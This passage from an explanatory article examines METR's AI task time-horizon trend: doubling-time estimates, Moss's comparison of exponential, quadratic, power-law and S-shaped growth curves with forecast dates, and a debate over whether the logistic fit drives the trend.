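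The new figure probably depends heavily on estimated human times, because METR had timed people on few of the longest tasks even in its previous suite. But a moderate error would not change the doubling time much. Going from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to one of 40 hours takes 9.4 doublings. If the newest horizons were overestimated by a factor of two, the number of doublings would fall to 8.4, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.

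The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also distort the trend, because horizons should grow quickly there even if the systems improve little. The best systems crossed it between GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and their horizons on the 228-task suite doubled about every 5.7 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, beyond the flat stretch, they doubled about every 3.7 months. Horizons therefore grew more slowly where growth should have been easier, which strengthens the case that progress sped up.

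The speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI warned. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2, which gives systems no external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Systems also did poorly on METR's new tasks that need judgement, which is another reason not to extend the trend beyond software.

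### Four growth curves

A doubling time describes progress fully only if growth is exponential. METR defends that assumption with its original study, in which an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

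In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared curves that are harder to tell apart. He estimated task difficulty and the growth of ability in one statistical model, using the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and tried four shapes for ability over time:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon;
- a quadratic curve, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking;
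- a power law, which can be faster or slower than exponential;
- an S-shaped curve that levels off.

All four curves fitted about equally well. Their log-likelihoods on results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their Brier scores were nearly identical. The next table shows when three of the curves reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Moss associates the 125-year horizon with an automated programmer in the forecasts of AI Futures, a forecasting group.

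| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats human times as exact. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed his initial guess about that date.

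His test makes it hard to separate the curves because it leaves out only one result at a time, and a system's other results largely reveal its ability. Predicting the newest systems' results from older systems alone would be closer to real forecasting.

METR's Thomas Kwa suggested adding the systems from 2019 onwards, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster power law would then fit best. When Moss added them, the curves' scores were even closer, differing by at most about 3 points. The older systems added a visible bend that no single smooth curve matched well. This bend agrees with METR's shorter doubling times for recent periods, so a curve that changes pace is worth testing alongside the other four, though Moss did not fit one.

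The November 2026 results make an early ceiling less likely, since the best horizons have continued to grow, but they do not clearly distinguish between the other three curves. The forecasts for a one-month horizon still overlap between March and October 2028, and the curves reach a work-week horizon well before they diverge. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) of Moss's straight line. This may not be a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, because METR's new figure comes from a different suite, and a change of suite can shift horizons considerably by itself. A fairer test would fit all the curves to systems of different ages that had attempted the same long tasks.

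Moss's work also gives a real example of how an error in the horizon's level shifts the forecast date. His two definitions of 80% success gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet horizons of 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a gap of 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that gap amounts to 20 months. The straight-line forecasts for an 80% horizon of one month are also 20 months apart, in February 2029 and October 2030.

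### Does the logistic curve create the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* questioned whether METR should assume a logistic success curve. If that assumption produced the exponential trend, the doubling time would reflect METR's choice of curve more than the systems' rate of improvement.

A METR staff member, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves produce the same trend. The staff member replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still got an exponential trend, although the error bars became huge because some of the fits were very bad. The staff member's alternative explanation for the trend was that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, systems consistently do worse on longer tasks, and their raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

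Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 minutes, and each system solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Solving ten more tasks then doubles the horizon, so if the best score rises by ten tasks every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. This calculation doesn't require fitting a logistic curve.

The spacing of the tasks affects how exponential growth looks in the raw scores, but it does not create the trend. If there were one task at every whole minute, the same systems would have the same horizons, but their scores would double every four months instead of rising by a fixed amount.

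Another commenter did not assume a fixed curve. They estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and kept the lengths at which a 50% success rate could not be ruled out. The resulting intervals were wider, but the trend was similar. On a logarithmic scale, even errors of 75–150% in individual horizons are small compared with growth of several hundredfold.

One sceptic in the discussion came to think that the logistic fit did not matter for the trend, but saw a greater risk in the choice of tasks, because the tasks cover the skills AI developers most want to improve. A steady rise in scores on such tasks could reflect real progress that is faster than progress on other tasks, and fitting a different curve would not reveal the difference.

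The fit can matter more for a single system. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon appeared to be 4.5 months ahead of the trend. When the sceptic compared success rates directly, the system was about a month ahead on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, on schedule on tasks of 4 to 8 hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of 8 to 16 hours. The sceptic estimated its real lead at one or two months and attributed much of the remaining difference to the fitted curve.
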